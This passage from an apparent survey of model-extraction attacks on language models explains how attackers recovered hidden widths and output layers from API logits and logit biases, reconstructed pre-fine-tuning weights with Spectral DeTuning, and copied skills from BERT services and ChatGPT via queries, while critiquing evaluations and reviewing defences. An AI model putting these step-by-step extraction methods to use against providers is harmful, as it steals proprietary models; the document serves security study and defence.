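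In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues use "stage" differently, to mean the point in a model's life when the attack takes place. They distinguish attacks during training, such as planting bad data, from attacks on a deployed model. All the attacks in the left column of the grid therefore fall into the deployment stage, whether they target pretraining or alignment. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly follows the training pipeline, so its "fine-tuning attack" means tampering with a model through fine-tuning. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. They list training-data extraction as a risk of pretraining but link model extraction to a type of attacker, one who sends many queries and adapts to the replies.

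The NIST taxonomy is the best choice for an incident report or a conversation between organisations, because it gives attacks shared names and identification numbers. It also records the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. Its index lists model extraction only for predictive systems, but the main text and a diagram include it for generative systems too. NIST has acknowledged an error on the index's first page, so it is safer to rely on the main text.

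The taxonomy is less reliable on what counts as success. Vassilev and colleagues describe a functionally equivalent model as one with "similar performance", but such a model must by definition give identical output on every input. They also credit Jagielski and colleagues with showing that extracting such a model is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no efficient method is known for the general case. But Jagielski and colleagues prove NP-hardness for checking whether two networks with known weights are equivalent, not for extraction. For extraction, they show that specially constructed networks can require an enormous number of queries.

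The table below applies each scheme to LoRD.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where LoRD falls |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | What produced the artefact in the victim | Alignment for two tests; possibly several stages for the other five tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Asset taken | Functionality |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Attacker's goal | Fidelity or task accuracy, depending on the score |
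| Liu and colleagues | Step of the attack | Distinctive in how it trains the surrogate |
| Vassilev and colleagues | When the attack happens, its objective, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge | Deployment stage; privacy compromise; query access |

None of these entries contradicts another. A complete description of an attack could use all five.

### Whether taking data or prompts counts

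The surveys differ on whether recovering training data or a hidden prompt counts as model extraction. Zhao and colleagues include both, arguing that training data is the source of what the model learned and that recovering it extracts private information directly from the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines model extraction as recovering a functional replica, but discusses leaked training data and system prompts under the same heading.

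Other papers treat data extraction and model extraction as separate attacks. Ti and colleagues separate data recovery from model reconstruction, and Vassilev and colleagues have separate classes for model, data and prompt extraction. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by what the attacker starts with and ends up with. In both training-data extraction and model extraction, the attacker starts with a model, but the first produces data and the second produces a model.

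The narrower usage is better for judging success, because the different artefacts need different tests. Zhao and colleagues define the result of a data extraction attack on a model $M$ as

$$E(M) = \{d \in D_{\text{train}} : \exists\, p \in P \text{ such that } \mathrm{sim}(M(p), d) > \tau\}$$

This is the set of training records $d$ for which at least one of the attacker's prompts $p$ makes the model produce text similar enough to $d$, as set by the threshold $\tau$. The attacker gets a list of records, which might include medical notes or passwords, rather than a model whose answers an evaluator could score.

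Defences against these attacks also differ. Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record from the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues note that it protects against data reconstruction and membership inference but gives no guarantee against model extraction. A company that treated all three attacks as one threat could protect its training records and still leave its model easy to copy.

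The case for counting prompts is weaker still, because no training stage produces a system prompt. Zhao and colleagues themselves judge a stolen prompt by running it on the original model and comparing the replies with those from the real prompt. The attacker still needs the victim's model, or another one, to run the prompt. Someone who uses the stolen instructions from a company's travel assistant with the same public API may have copied the product but not the model.

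The argument for including training data is stronger, because an attacker can use it to build a surrogate. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes an attack that prompts a model with the special markers used to lay out conversations in post-training. Many of the resulting texts are identical or very close to examples from the model's post-training data. Checking this requires the real training examples, so the attack was tested only on models whose developers publish them. The attack targets the post-training stage, but the artefact it extracts is data. If the attacker then trains a base model on the recovered examples, that model is a surrogate, and an evaluator can measure how closely it matches the victim.

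## Attacks on what pretraining produced

Two attacks recover weights that date from pretraining. Carlini and colleagues extract the output layer through a grey-box interface, while Spectral DeTuning uses the weights of several fine-tuned models to recover the weights of the pretrained model they all came from.

### Why logits reveal a model's width

Before a language model scores the next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's hidden size, or width. The output layer is a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the hidden state $g(p)$ for a prompt $p$ gives the logits:

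$$z(p) = W\,g(p)$$

The width is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. The smallest LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of $W$, so all the lists lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions.

An attacker can measure that dimension without seeing $W$. They collect the logits for $n$ prompts and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$. If $H$ is the matrix of the corresponding hidden states, then

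$$Q = WH, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(Q) \le h$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns of which none is a linear combination of the others. Here the rank equals $h$ if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $h$, which is nearly always true once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts. The rank therefore rises with each new prompt until it reaches $h$, the model's width, and then stays there.

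Suppose a tiny model has five tokens and a hidden size of two, and three prompts produce the hidden states $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 & 2 \\ 4 & 7 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker sees only $Q$. Its third column is twice the first minus the second, and any further prompt would add another combination of the first two. The rank is two, so the hidden size is two.

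Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions in which the columns vary and gives each a size, called its singular value. Directions that come from the model have much larger singular values than those that come from rounding. The attacker sorts the values and looks for the largest proportional drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop appeared after they sent slightly more than 2,048 prompts.

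### Recovering the output layer up to a linear map

The same matrix gives the attacker a version of the output layer. In the toy case, they can simply use the first two columns of $Q$ as their copy, $\tilde{W}$. These columns equal the real layer multiplied by a matrix $G$ that contains the first two hidden states:

$$\tilde{W} = WG, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The copy computes the third prompt's logits from the hidden state $(2,-1)$, while the victim computes the same logits from $(-1,3)$. For larger models, Carlini and colleagues build the copy from the SVD because it is numerically more precise, but the attacker still gets $WG$ without knowing $G$.

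More queries cannot remove this uncertainty completely. For any invertible matrix $S$,

$$Wg(p) = (WS)\left(S^{-1}g(p)\right)$$

A model with output layer $WS$ therefore gives the same outputs as the victim if its earlier layers produce $S^{-1}g(p)$. Carlini and colleagues prove that common transformer designs can always be adjusted this way for at least some choices of $S$, so nobody can recover $W$ exactly from outputs alone.

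Most language models normalise the hidden state just before the output layer, which places all hidden states on a sphere. The output layer's weight matrix $W$ stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker who works out the ellipsoid's shape knows $W$ up to a rotation or reflection. However, Carlini and colleagues' method for this would need about 8.4 million complete lists of logits for a model of width 4,096, and they demonstrated it only on a Pythia model with 14 million parameters.

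### Getting logits from a restricted interface

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned complete logits. But in early 2024, OpenAI's API returned the five highest log probabilities and let customers add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. An attacker could combine these two features to recover the complete logits.

The attacker picks the most likely token, $R$, as a reference and adds a large bias $B$ to four other tokens, which lifts them into the top five. Each log probability $y$ is the token's biased logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in that reply. Subtracting one log probability from another cancels the constant:

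$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query gives four logits relative to the reference, so recovering the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for one prompt. Finding only the hidden size takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs logits for slightly more tokens than the hidden size, not for the whole vocabulary.

Withholding log probabilities would not have stopped the attack if attackers could still set token biases. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the smallest bias that works shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log probabilities were available.

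### What the attack recovered in 2024

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models, whose weights they could check. For five of them, the recovered width was within 1 of the true value. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768. At its usual numerical precision, the model's hidden states vary in only 757 directions, so the attack measured the width the model uses.

To check a recovered layer, they found the matrix that best aligned it with the real one and measured the remaining root-mean-square error. The error ranged from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $6 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with $2 \times 10^{-2}$ for a randomly initialised model. Alignment alone could not have produced such small errors. For the smallest LLaMA model, it fits 4,096 numbers to each column of 32,000 weights, and fitting an unrelated random matrix that way would leave about 93 percent of the original error.

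They then attacked five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full output layer | Error in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | $7 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Correct, but withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |
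| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Correct, but withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. The errors for ada and babbage come from comparing the recovered layers with the real ones. Evidence this strong is rare for attacks on commercial models, since the owner normally has no reason to help.

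Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire output layers of two of the five models, ada and babbage. For the other three, they recovered only the layer's width and did not extract the rest, to protect the weights, according to the notes to the paper's results. One sentence in the paper overstates this by reporting that recovery of the entire layer worked on all five models.

### A second team and a less certain number

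Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and showed that an attacker can work from probabilities instead of logits. Taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of those logarithms recovers the logits up to an additive constant, so the results lie in a space whose dimension is at most the model's width.

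Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities from a February 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated the model's width at 4,096 because corrupted outputs would make the measured width too large and developers traditionally choose powers of two.

The first reason is sound, since a few hundred faulty outputs could explain the difference. The second is weaker, because babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and some LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650, and 4,096 is a plausible guess below it. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of width 4,096 do. That estimate assumes that the guessed width is right and that the model has ordinary proportions. Nobody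 outside OpenAI can check either number against the widths that Carlini and colleagues withheld, and those widths came from other versions of the model.

Finlayson and colleagues focused more on auditing than theft. The space that contains a model's outputs can be used to identify the model. In their test on a Pythia model, an output from one checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) fitted that checkpoint's space but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. A customer could use this method to detect unannounced changes to a provider's model. Comparing the spaces before and after fine-tuning or alignment could also help show whether the recovered layer has stayed the same since pretraining.

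### What has changed since

Carlini and colleagues discovered the method in 2020, and it still worked on major commercial models when they began writing their paper. After they disclosed it privately, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) that major models no longer accept the queries it used. The attack is therefore evidence about past APIs that offered log probabilities and a logit bias.

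The underlying geometry remains, so a provider that returns detailed scores still has to disguise them. Adding fresh random noise to each reply works poorly, because an attacker can repeat the same prompt and average the results. In Boyle and colleagues' experiments, this protection began to fail at around 40 repetitions. They propose computing the noise from the hidden state and a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same noise and averaging doesn't help.

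Even noise can reveal the width if it preserves too much of the model's output. Boyle and colleagues generated random numbers and sorted them to match the order of the logits from Mistral-7B, an open model. The sorted numbers alone were enough to reveal the model's width. Their preferred defence compresses the differences between logits with a smooth function and then adds the keyed noise. It resisted every attack they tried and kept text quality high, but no outside attackers have tested it.

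A provider can also make the attack return the wrong width. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's output layer and fed them random noise, which made the model's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. A clean drop in the singular values is therefore strong evidence about the outputs, but it doesn't prove how the developer built the model.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the same geometry to improve language model inversion, which reconstructs hidden prompts from outputs. It proves that a model's output probabilities determine its final hidden state up to a linear map. An attacker can therefore compress a long list of probabilities to as many numbers as the hidden state has dimensions, without losing any information about that state. The paper doesn't recover more of the model's weights.

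### How much of the model the attacker gets

The output layer is a small part of a large model. In the smallest LLaMA model, it contains $32{,}000 \times 4{,}096$ weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2 percent of the model's 7 billion parameters. In the 65-billion-parameter version, with a width of 8,192, the share is about 0.4 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning this layer. The width may be more useful to a competitor because it gives a rough idea of the model's total size.

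They also saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers. It depends on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, and the same reasoning doesn't hold for the earlier layers because they apply nonlinear functions.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that the obstacle is partly a lack of information, because different settings of the layer beneath can produce identical outputs. In a toy network of width 64, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix (87.5 percent) without affecting any output. The share is that high because the example was designed with inputs that vary in only eight of the 64 dimensions, so they never use most of the matrix. The example shows that the problem can occur, but not how many weights it would hide in a production model.

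Khilar's toy network also shows that the width is easier to recover than the layer. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the random noise in the logits, while the measured width stayed correct at every noise level tested. Reporting the right width for a noisy interface therefore doesn't show that an attacker recovered the weights accurately.

### Low-rank fine-tuning and the hidden base model

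Spectral DeTuning works on models that developers fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This popular technique is much cheaper than updating every weight. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_{\mathcal{P}}$ and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the change:

$$W' = W_{\mathcal{P}} + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The rank of the change, $r$, is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a change of rank 64 requires training about 524,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million weights in the full matrix.

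After training, the developer can merge the change into the base and release only $W'$. Anyone who had $B$ and $A$ could subtract their product and get the base back, but the merged weights don't show where the base ends and the change begins. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, show that several merged models can give the base away if they all started from it. For the $i$-th model,

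$$W'_i = W_{\mathcal{P}} + M_i, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(M_i) \le r$$

Each model's weights equal the same base weights plus a different low-rank change. An attacker can't identify the base from one model, because the equation would also hold if the base were that model's own weights and the change were zero. With two models, the attacker can subtract one's weights from the other's to cancel the base, but many pairs of low-rank changes would give the same result. Each additional model rules out more candidates for the base.

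Spectral DeTuning looks for the base $W$ and the changes $M_i$ that fit all the models as closely as possible:

$$\min_{W,\,M_1,\dots,M_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| W'_i - (W + M_i) \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{rank}(M_i) \le r$$

Solving for everything at once is hard, so the method alternates between two easier problems. It starts with the average of the fine-tuned matrices as a guess for the base, $W^*$. It subtracts this guess from each model and uses SVD to keep only the $r$ strongest directions of what remains, which gives an estimate of that model's change, $M_i^*$. It then removes the estimated changes and averages again:

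$$W^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(W'_i - M_i^*\right)$$

The new average is usually closer to the base, which improves the next estimates of the changes, and the cycle repeats. Each of the two steps has an exact solution, but the whole procedure is not guaranteed to reach the true base. The attacker treats each layer separately and does not need to run the model or collect data. Recovering the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

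Horwitz and colleagues found that the method works better if it starts by assuming the changes have rank one and raises the assumed rank whenever progress stalls. On Stable Diffusion, an image generator, more than 95 percent of layers then reached a mean squared error of $10^{-16}$ or lower, compared with fewer than 40 percent when the method used the full rank from the start.

The attacker doesn't need to know the rank in advance. Subtracting one model's weight matrix from another's leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the ranks of their changes, and the attacker can work out the individual ranks by comparing many pairs. Horwitz and colleagues tried hundreds of combinations and got the correct ranks in all of them. The same subtraction also identifies a model that came from a different base, because the difference is no longer low-rank.

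### How closely Spectral DeTuning recovered the base

Horwitz and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier (ViT), Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Mistral-7B. They trained the Mistral versions with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alignment method. The table gives the average base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error in each layer, so a fall of two means a typical weight is ten times closer to its true value.

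| Base model | Fine-tuned models used | Error of one fine-tuned model | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, from supervised versions | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, from DPO versions | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

The third column matters because fine-tuning with LoRA barely changes the weights. A Mistral model after supervised fine-tuning differs from its base by only about 0.00005 per weight, so a small error alone would prove little. After recovery, the typical difference is about 0.000000006, several thousand times smaller. Averaging the 12 models reduced the error only from −8.7 to −9.3.

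A drawback of averaging logarithms is that a few badly recovered layers hardly affect the score. Horwitz and colleagues chose this measure because ordinary averages made a mostly successful recovery look poor. But a single bad layer can still affect what a model produces, so they also compared outputs. For Stable Diffusion, the perceptual distance between images from the recovered and original models was 0.009, compared with 0.514 for a fine-tuned model. Text from the recovered Mistral models was also much closer to the original's, though for the supervised versions the closeness varied widely between ten random selections of models.

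A recovered model could have a low weight error and still behave differently from the base model. The DPO versions gave the lowest weight errors in the study, but the recovered model reproduced the base model's text only when the attacker had eight DPO versions.

An attacker without access to the true base weights can still get some idea of whether the attack worked. In a Stable Diffusion test, the remaining mismatch in the equations, which the attacker can calculate, had a 0.994 correlation with the true weight error.

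### What Spectral DeTuning requires

The attacker needs the complete weights of several models made from the same base through low-rank changes. Recovering the private base would matter most if it lacked safety training, but in 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no foundation model released in several versions with LoRA alignment.

Horwitz and colleagues tested their method on public base models, so they could measure the error. The Stable Diffusion versions came from an online marketplace, so they represent models that people make and share. The Mistral versions were more artificial, since the researchers trained all of them with the same recipe on random 80 percent samples of the same data. These tests are good evidence that the method works when its conditions hold, but they don't show anyone recovering a base model that a company had kept secret.

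The number of models needed grows with the rank of the changes. With five ViT models, the error score was −15.6 for rank-8 changes but only −4.8 for rank-32 changes, little better than the score of a single fine-tuned model in the main test. Full fine-tuning can change a matrix in every direction, which removes the low-rank structure the method relies on. Horwitz and colleagues say this is probably the hardest case and leave it to future work.

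## Attacks on what fine-tuning added

A developer who fine-tunes a public model adds a skill to weights that anyone can download. An attacker who starts from the same or a similar public model needs to copy only that skill, so task-specific models are the easiest to copy.

A narrow task also gives the attacker less to learn. A service that labels sentences as positive or negative has only two possible answers, and the attacker knows what kind of text to send. *Model Extraction*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, rates such attacks as relatively easy when a service has no safeguards such as query limits, and harder when the model's outputs are complex.

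### Copying BERT services with random words

BERT turns a text into a series of vectors. To build a classifier from it, a developer adds a small layer with random starting weights, then trains the whole network on labelled examples. In 2019, when fine-tuning BERT had become a popular way to build language services, Krishna and colleagues ran experiments in which the attacker trained a model the same way, but used the victim's replies in place of the labels.

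The attacks targeted four kinds of model. SST2 models classify a sentence as positive or negative, and MNLI models determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SQuAD models find the answer to a question in a paragraph, and BoolQ models answer yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Some queries used real Wikipedia text, while others were random words from a Wikipedia vocabulary. For tasks with two inputs, Krishna and colleagues used simple rules to connect the inputs. They made the second MNLI sentence by replacing three words of the first. They made each SQuAD question from words in the paragraph, adding a word such as "what" at the start and a question mark at the end. One such question was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?"

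The table gives each surrogate's task accuracy and then its agreement with the victim, both measured on the task's real test questions. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit when two answers share some words.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate from random words | Surrogate from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% / 92.8% | 91.4% / 94.9% |
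| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% / 80.4% | 77.8% / 82.2% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% / 72.5% |
| BoolQ, more queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | Not reported | 72.7% / 84.7% |

These surrogates used the victim's probabilities. When they had only its labels, their accuracy on the three classification tasks fell by less than one percentage point.

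The BoolQ scores make the attack look more successful than it was, because a model that always gave the more common answer would score 62.1 percent. The five-dollar surrogate achieved only about a third of the victim's improvement over that baseline. With 50 times as many queries, it achieved about three quarters.

Training on a small share of the real data produced a more accurate model than making a large number of queries. On MNLI, a BERT model trained on a tenth of the real examples scored 81.9 percent. No surrogate trained on Wikipedia text got above 79.7 percent, even with ten times as many queries as the full training set had examples. The attack is therefore most useful to someone who can't easily get labelled examples.

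### How much of the score came from BERT

Because the added layer starts with random weights, BERT should do little better than guessing before it trains on the victim's replies. The surrogate therefore learned the task from the victim, but it could learn from nonsense queries largely because it was pretrained. Krishna and colleagues showed this by training QANet, a small network without a pretrained language model, on the victim's answers. QANet reached 79.5 F1 with real SQuAD questions, so it could learn the task, but only 58.9 with the Wikipedia queries that had given BERT 86.1.

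The attacker also raised the surrogate's F1 score to 89.2 by replacing BERT with XLNet, a stronger public model, and training it on the same replies from the victim. Two attacks that copy equally well can therefore reach different accuracies because one attacker started with a better model.

High agreement with the victim on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of copying, because models trained separately on the same data can agree even more. On real SQuAD questions, the surrogate trained on Wikipedia queries agreed with its victim at 86.6 F1. Krishna and colleagues trained five victims on the same data with different random seeds, and these agreed with one another at 90.4 F1.

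On nonsense queries, the order reversed, and the surrogates agreed with their victim more than the separately trained victims agreed with each other. The F1 scores were 59.2 and 53.0 on new Wikipedia queries, and 50.5 and 41.2 on random words. This suggests that the surrogates learned some quirks of their particular victim, but the scores are too low for functional equivalence.

Random-word attacks depend on the victim answering nonsense as if it were a real question. Krishna and colleagues also attacked a SQuAD model that could mark questions as unanswerable, and it marked 97.2 percent of the random queries that way. The surrogate scored only 26.6 F1 on answerable questions, while the victim scored 82.1.

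Two later papers used copied BERT models for further attacks. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), the attacker fine-tunes the public BERT release on a victim's replies, aiming for accuracy comparable to the victim's, and then uses the copy to craft adversarial examples. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021), the attacker uses the copy to infer private attributes. The attacker may start from a different architecture than the victim's and send queries that differ in kind from the text the victim was trained on.

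### Model Leeching: one skill from a general chatbot

In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) targeted ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo instead of a purpose-built classifier. They wanted to copy only its ability to find answers in a paragraph, so they put the SQuAD questions into a prompt template with instructions to return, in a fixed format, the exact answer from the paragraph and the sentence containing it, or to answer "UNSURE".

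Birch and colleagues asked about 100,000 questions and got 83,335 usable replies in 48 hours, for $50. They fine-tuned six small public models from the BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa families on 76,130 of these replies and kept the other 7,205 for testing.

The best surrogate, based on RoBERTa Large, gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73 percent of the time, with an F1 of 0.87. These figures measure fidelity. Task accuracy is measured against SQuAD's own answers, which the surrogate matched exactly 75 percent of the time and ChatGPT 74 percent, both with an F1 of 0.87.

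These numbers should be compared with a control in which Birch and colleagues trained the same six models on SQuAD's own answers. The surrogates resembled ChatGPT more than these baselines did, but by at most about 10 percent on exact match and 5 percent on F1. Most of the similarity would therefore have arisen without ChatGPT, since models that answer correctly often give the same answer. The extra similarity is the better estimate of what the surrogates learned from ChatGPT.

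The surrogates and baselines scored about the same on SQuAD, so an attacker who had the dataset's answers would have gained little accuracy by querying ChatGPT. Querying saves money when the attacker has questions but no answers. Birch and colleagues estimated that a commercial labelling service would have charged $3,600 to label the data.

The 73 percent similarity score also measures agreement only on questions that ChatGPT answered in the required format. Birch and colleagues discarded about one reply in six because the request failed or the reply was faulty, and drew their test questions from the rest.

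They then used the best surrogate to prepare an attack on ChatGPT. They added false but plausible sentences to the paragraphs, found the versions that most often misled the surrogate, and sent those to ChatGPT. They report that this selection raised the attack's success rate by 11 percent against ChatGPT, about 26 percent against the surrogate, and 27 percent against the baseline, which had not been trained on ChatGPT's replies. The examples therefore seem to exploit weaknesses that many reading-comprehension models share, and an attacker might have found such examples without copying ChatGPT.

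*JudgeStealer* (2026) classifies Model Leeching as functionality extraction, which correctly describes the attack's goal but doesn't identify the training stage that produced the extracted skill. ChatGPT's skill at finding answers could come from pretraining, fine-tuning or both. Birch and colleagues' baseline separates ChatGPT's influence from that of the public base model and the dataset, but they had no earlier version of ChatGPT to compare, so they couldn't separate what it learned in fine-tuning from what it already knew.

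### QEDKS: growing questions from a few seeds

Model Leeching needs a ready-made set of questions. *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes QEDKS, a method that is meant to generate the questions during the attack, so that the attacker needs no expertise in the victim's subject.

The attacker begins with a few open-ended prompts that contain no specialist terms. A program extracts the names of concepts from the victim's replies, and the attacker uses further prompts to check which of them belong to the domain. For each concept, the attacker asks what it is, what types it has, what it does and what it is part of. In Li and colleagues' example, the attacker asks for the definition of "anaphylaxis", its main types, its effects on the body and the broader condition it belongs to.

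These questions form a pool. The attacker picks the next one by having the surrogate answer the questions and measuring the perplexity of each answer $a$, which is high when the surrogate gives its own words low probability:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_S(a) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_S(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})\right)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_S$ is the surrogate's probability for each token. If the surrogate gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. If it gave every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity would be 10, and the attacker would send that question to the victim first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity is only a rough guide, since a model can be confident and wrong.

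The victim's reply then determines what happens next:

- If it differs enough in meaning from the surrogate's answer, the attacker asks the victim to explain the surrogate's mistake, and adds the explanation to the training data.
- If it covers several topics, which the attacker detects from a sharp change in meaning between neighbouring sentences, the attacker splits it up and asks a follow-up question about each part.
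- At regular intervals, the attacker groups recent answers by topic and asks a question from the smallest group, so that the attack doesn't stay on one subject.

The surrogate trains on the victim's replies as they accumulate. Li and colleagues report a budget of 500 queries, but their published algorithm counts rounds, and a round can include a second request for a correction. The count also leaves out the opening prompts, which come before the first round. An evaluator comparing query budgets should count every request the victim received.

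*MapSteal* (2026) also generates questions from a fixed set of starting points, called roots, and divides the work among them. Its budget counts only usable answers, so failed requests don't use any of it. The same stated budget could therefore mean different numbers of requests for MapSteal and QEDKS.

### What QEDKS added to its starting model

Li and colleagues measured task accuracy on three medical and three financial tests, and reported the untuned models' scores before the attack. The table gives their results for a surrogate based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The last column shows the surrogate's gain in accuracy divided by the original gap between its accuracy and the target's.

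| Test | Before the attack | After QEDKS | Target model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 49.0% | 62.0% | 75.5% | 49% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 55.3% | 74.9% | 80.1% | 79% |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 24.7% | 43.1% | 64.9% | 46% |
| FOMC (monetary policy) | 41.0% | 54.0% | 67.1% | 50% |
| HeadLine (financial news) | 78.7% | 83.9% | 88.3% | 54% |
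| FPB (financial sentiment) | 65.9% | 68.8% | 73.0% | 41% |

The surrogates' starting scores affect how impressive the results look. On HeadLine, the surrogate reached 95 percent of the target's accuracy, but it already had 89 percent before the first query. On FPB, a surrogate based on Gemma 2 gained 26.6 points, rising from 41.9 to 68.5 percent, while the Llama surrogate gained 2.9 points. Both finished at nearly the same score, so their gains differ mostly because their starting scores did.

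Most of the improvement did not depend on how QEDKS generates questions. Li and colleagues also trained the Llama surrogate on replies to 500 plain questions, as their version of Model Leeching. This surrogate gained 9.1 points on MedQA, reaching 58.1 percent, compared with a gain of 13 points for QEDKS. On ChemProt it beat QEDKS, with 44.7 percent. Removing the follow-up questions from QEDKS lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on MedQA and 1.8 on FOMC. Removing the feedback lowered it by 3.1 points on MedQA but only 0.1 on FOMC, which is well within the variation between runs.

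The claim that QEDKS needs fewer queries is less well supported. Li and colleagues write that it reached 59.5 percent on MedQA with 30 percent of its budget, already surpassing both competing attacks, Model Leeching and EvoKD, at full budget. It did beat Model Leeching, but their own results show that EvoKD scored 60.5 percent.

It is also unclear which model they attacked. In the description of the experiments, the targets are Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned on specialist text, but in the results the target is ChatGPT-4.1. Only an attack on the fine-tuned Llama models would be a good test of copying what fine-tuning added, because they would share the surrogate's base. ChatGPT-4.1 also has no single specialism to discover, so the attacker would presumably have to steer the opening prompts towards medicine or finance.

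The starting scores separate what the surrogate gained in the attack from what its base could already do, but they don't distinguish learning the victim's particular answers from just getting better at medical tests. Training the same base on 500 medical answers from another source would be a useful control. Li and colleagues also did not measure agreement with the victim (fidelity), which can differ from task accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' matched comparison, QEDKS had higher fidelity than Model Leeching but lower task accuracy.

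### Subtracting a public base

Someone who holds the fine-tuned weights can isolate what fine-tuning added by subtracting the base, as long as the base is public. For a layer with four weights, the tuned matrix $W'$, the base $W$ and the update $\Delta W = W' - W$ might be:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.51 & -0.18 \\ 0.12 & 0.34 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & -0.20 \\ 0.10 & 0.30 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0.02 \\ 0.02 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}$$

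The second row of $\Delta W$ is twice the first, so the update has rank one, as it would with rank-one LoRA. If the developer merged LoRA's two thin matrices into the weights, subtraction recovers their product $BA$ but not $B$ and $A$, since many pairs of matrices have the same product.

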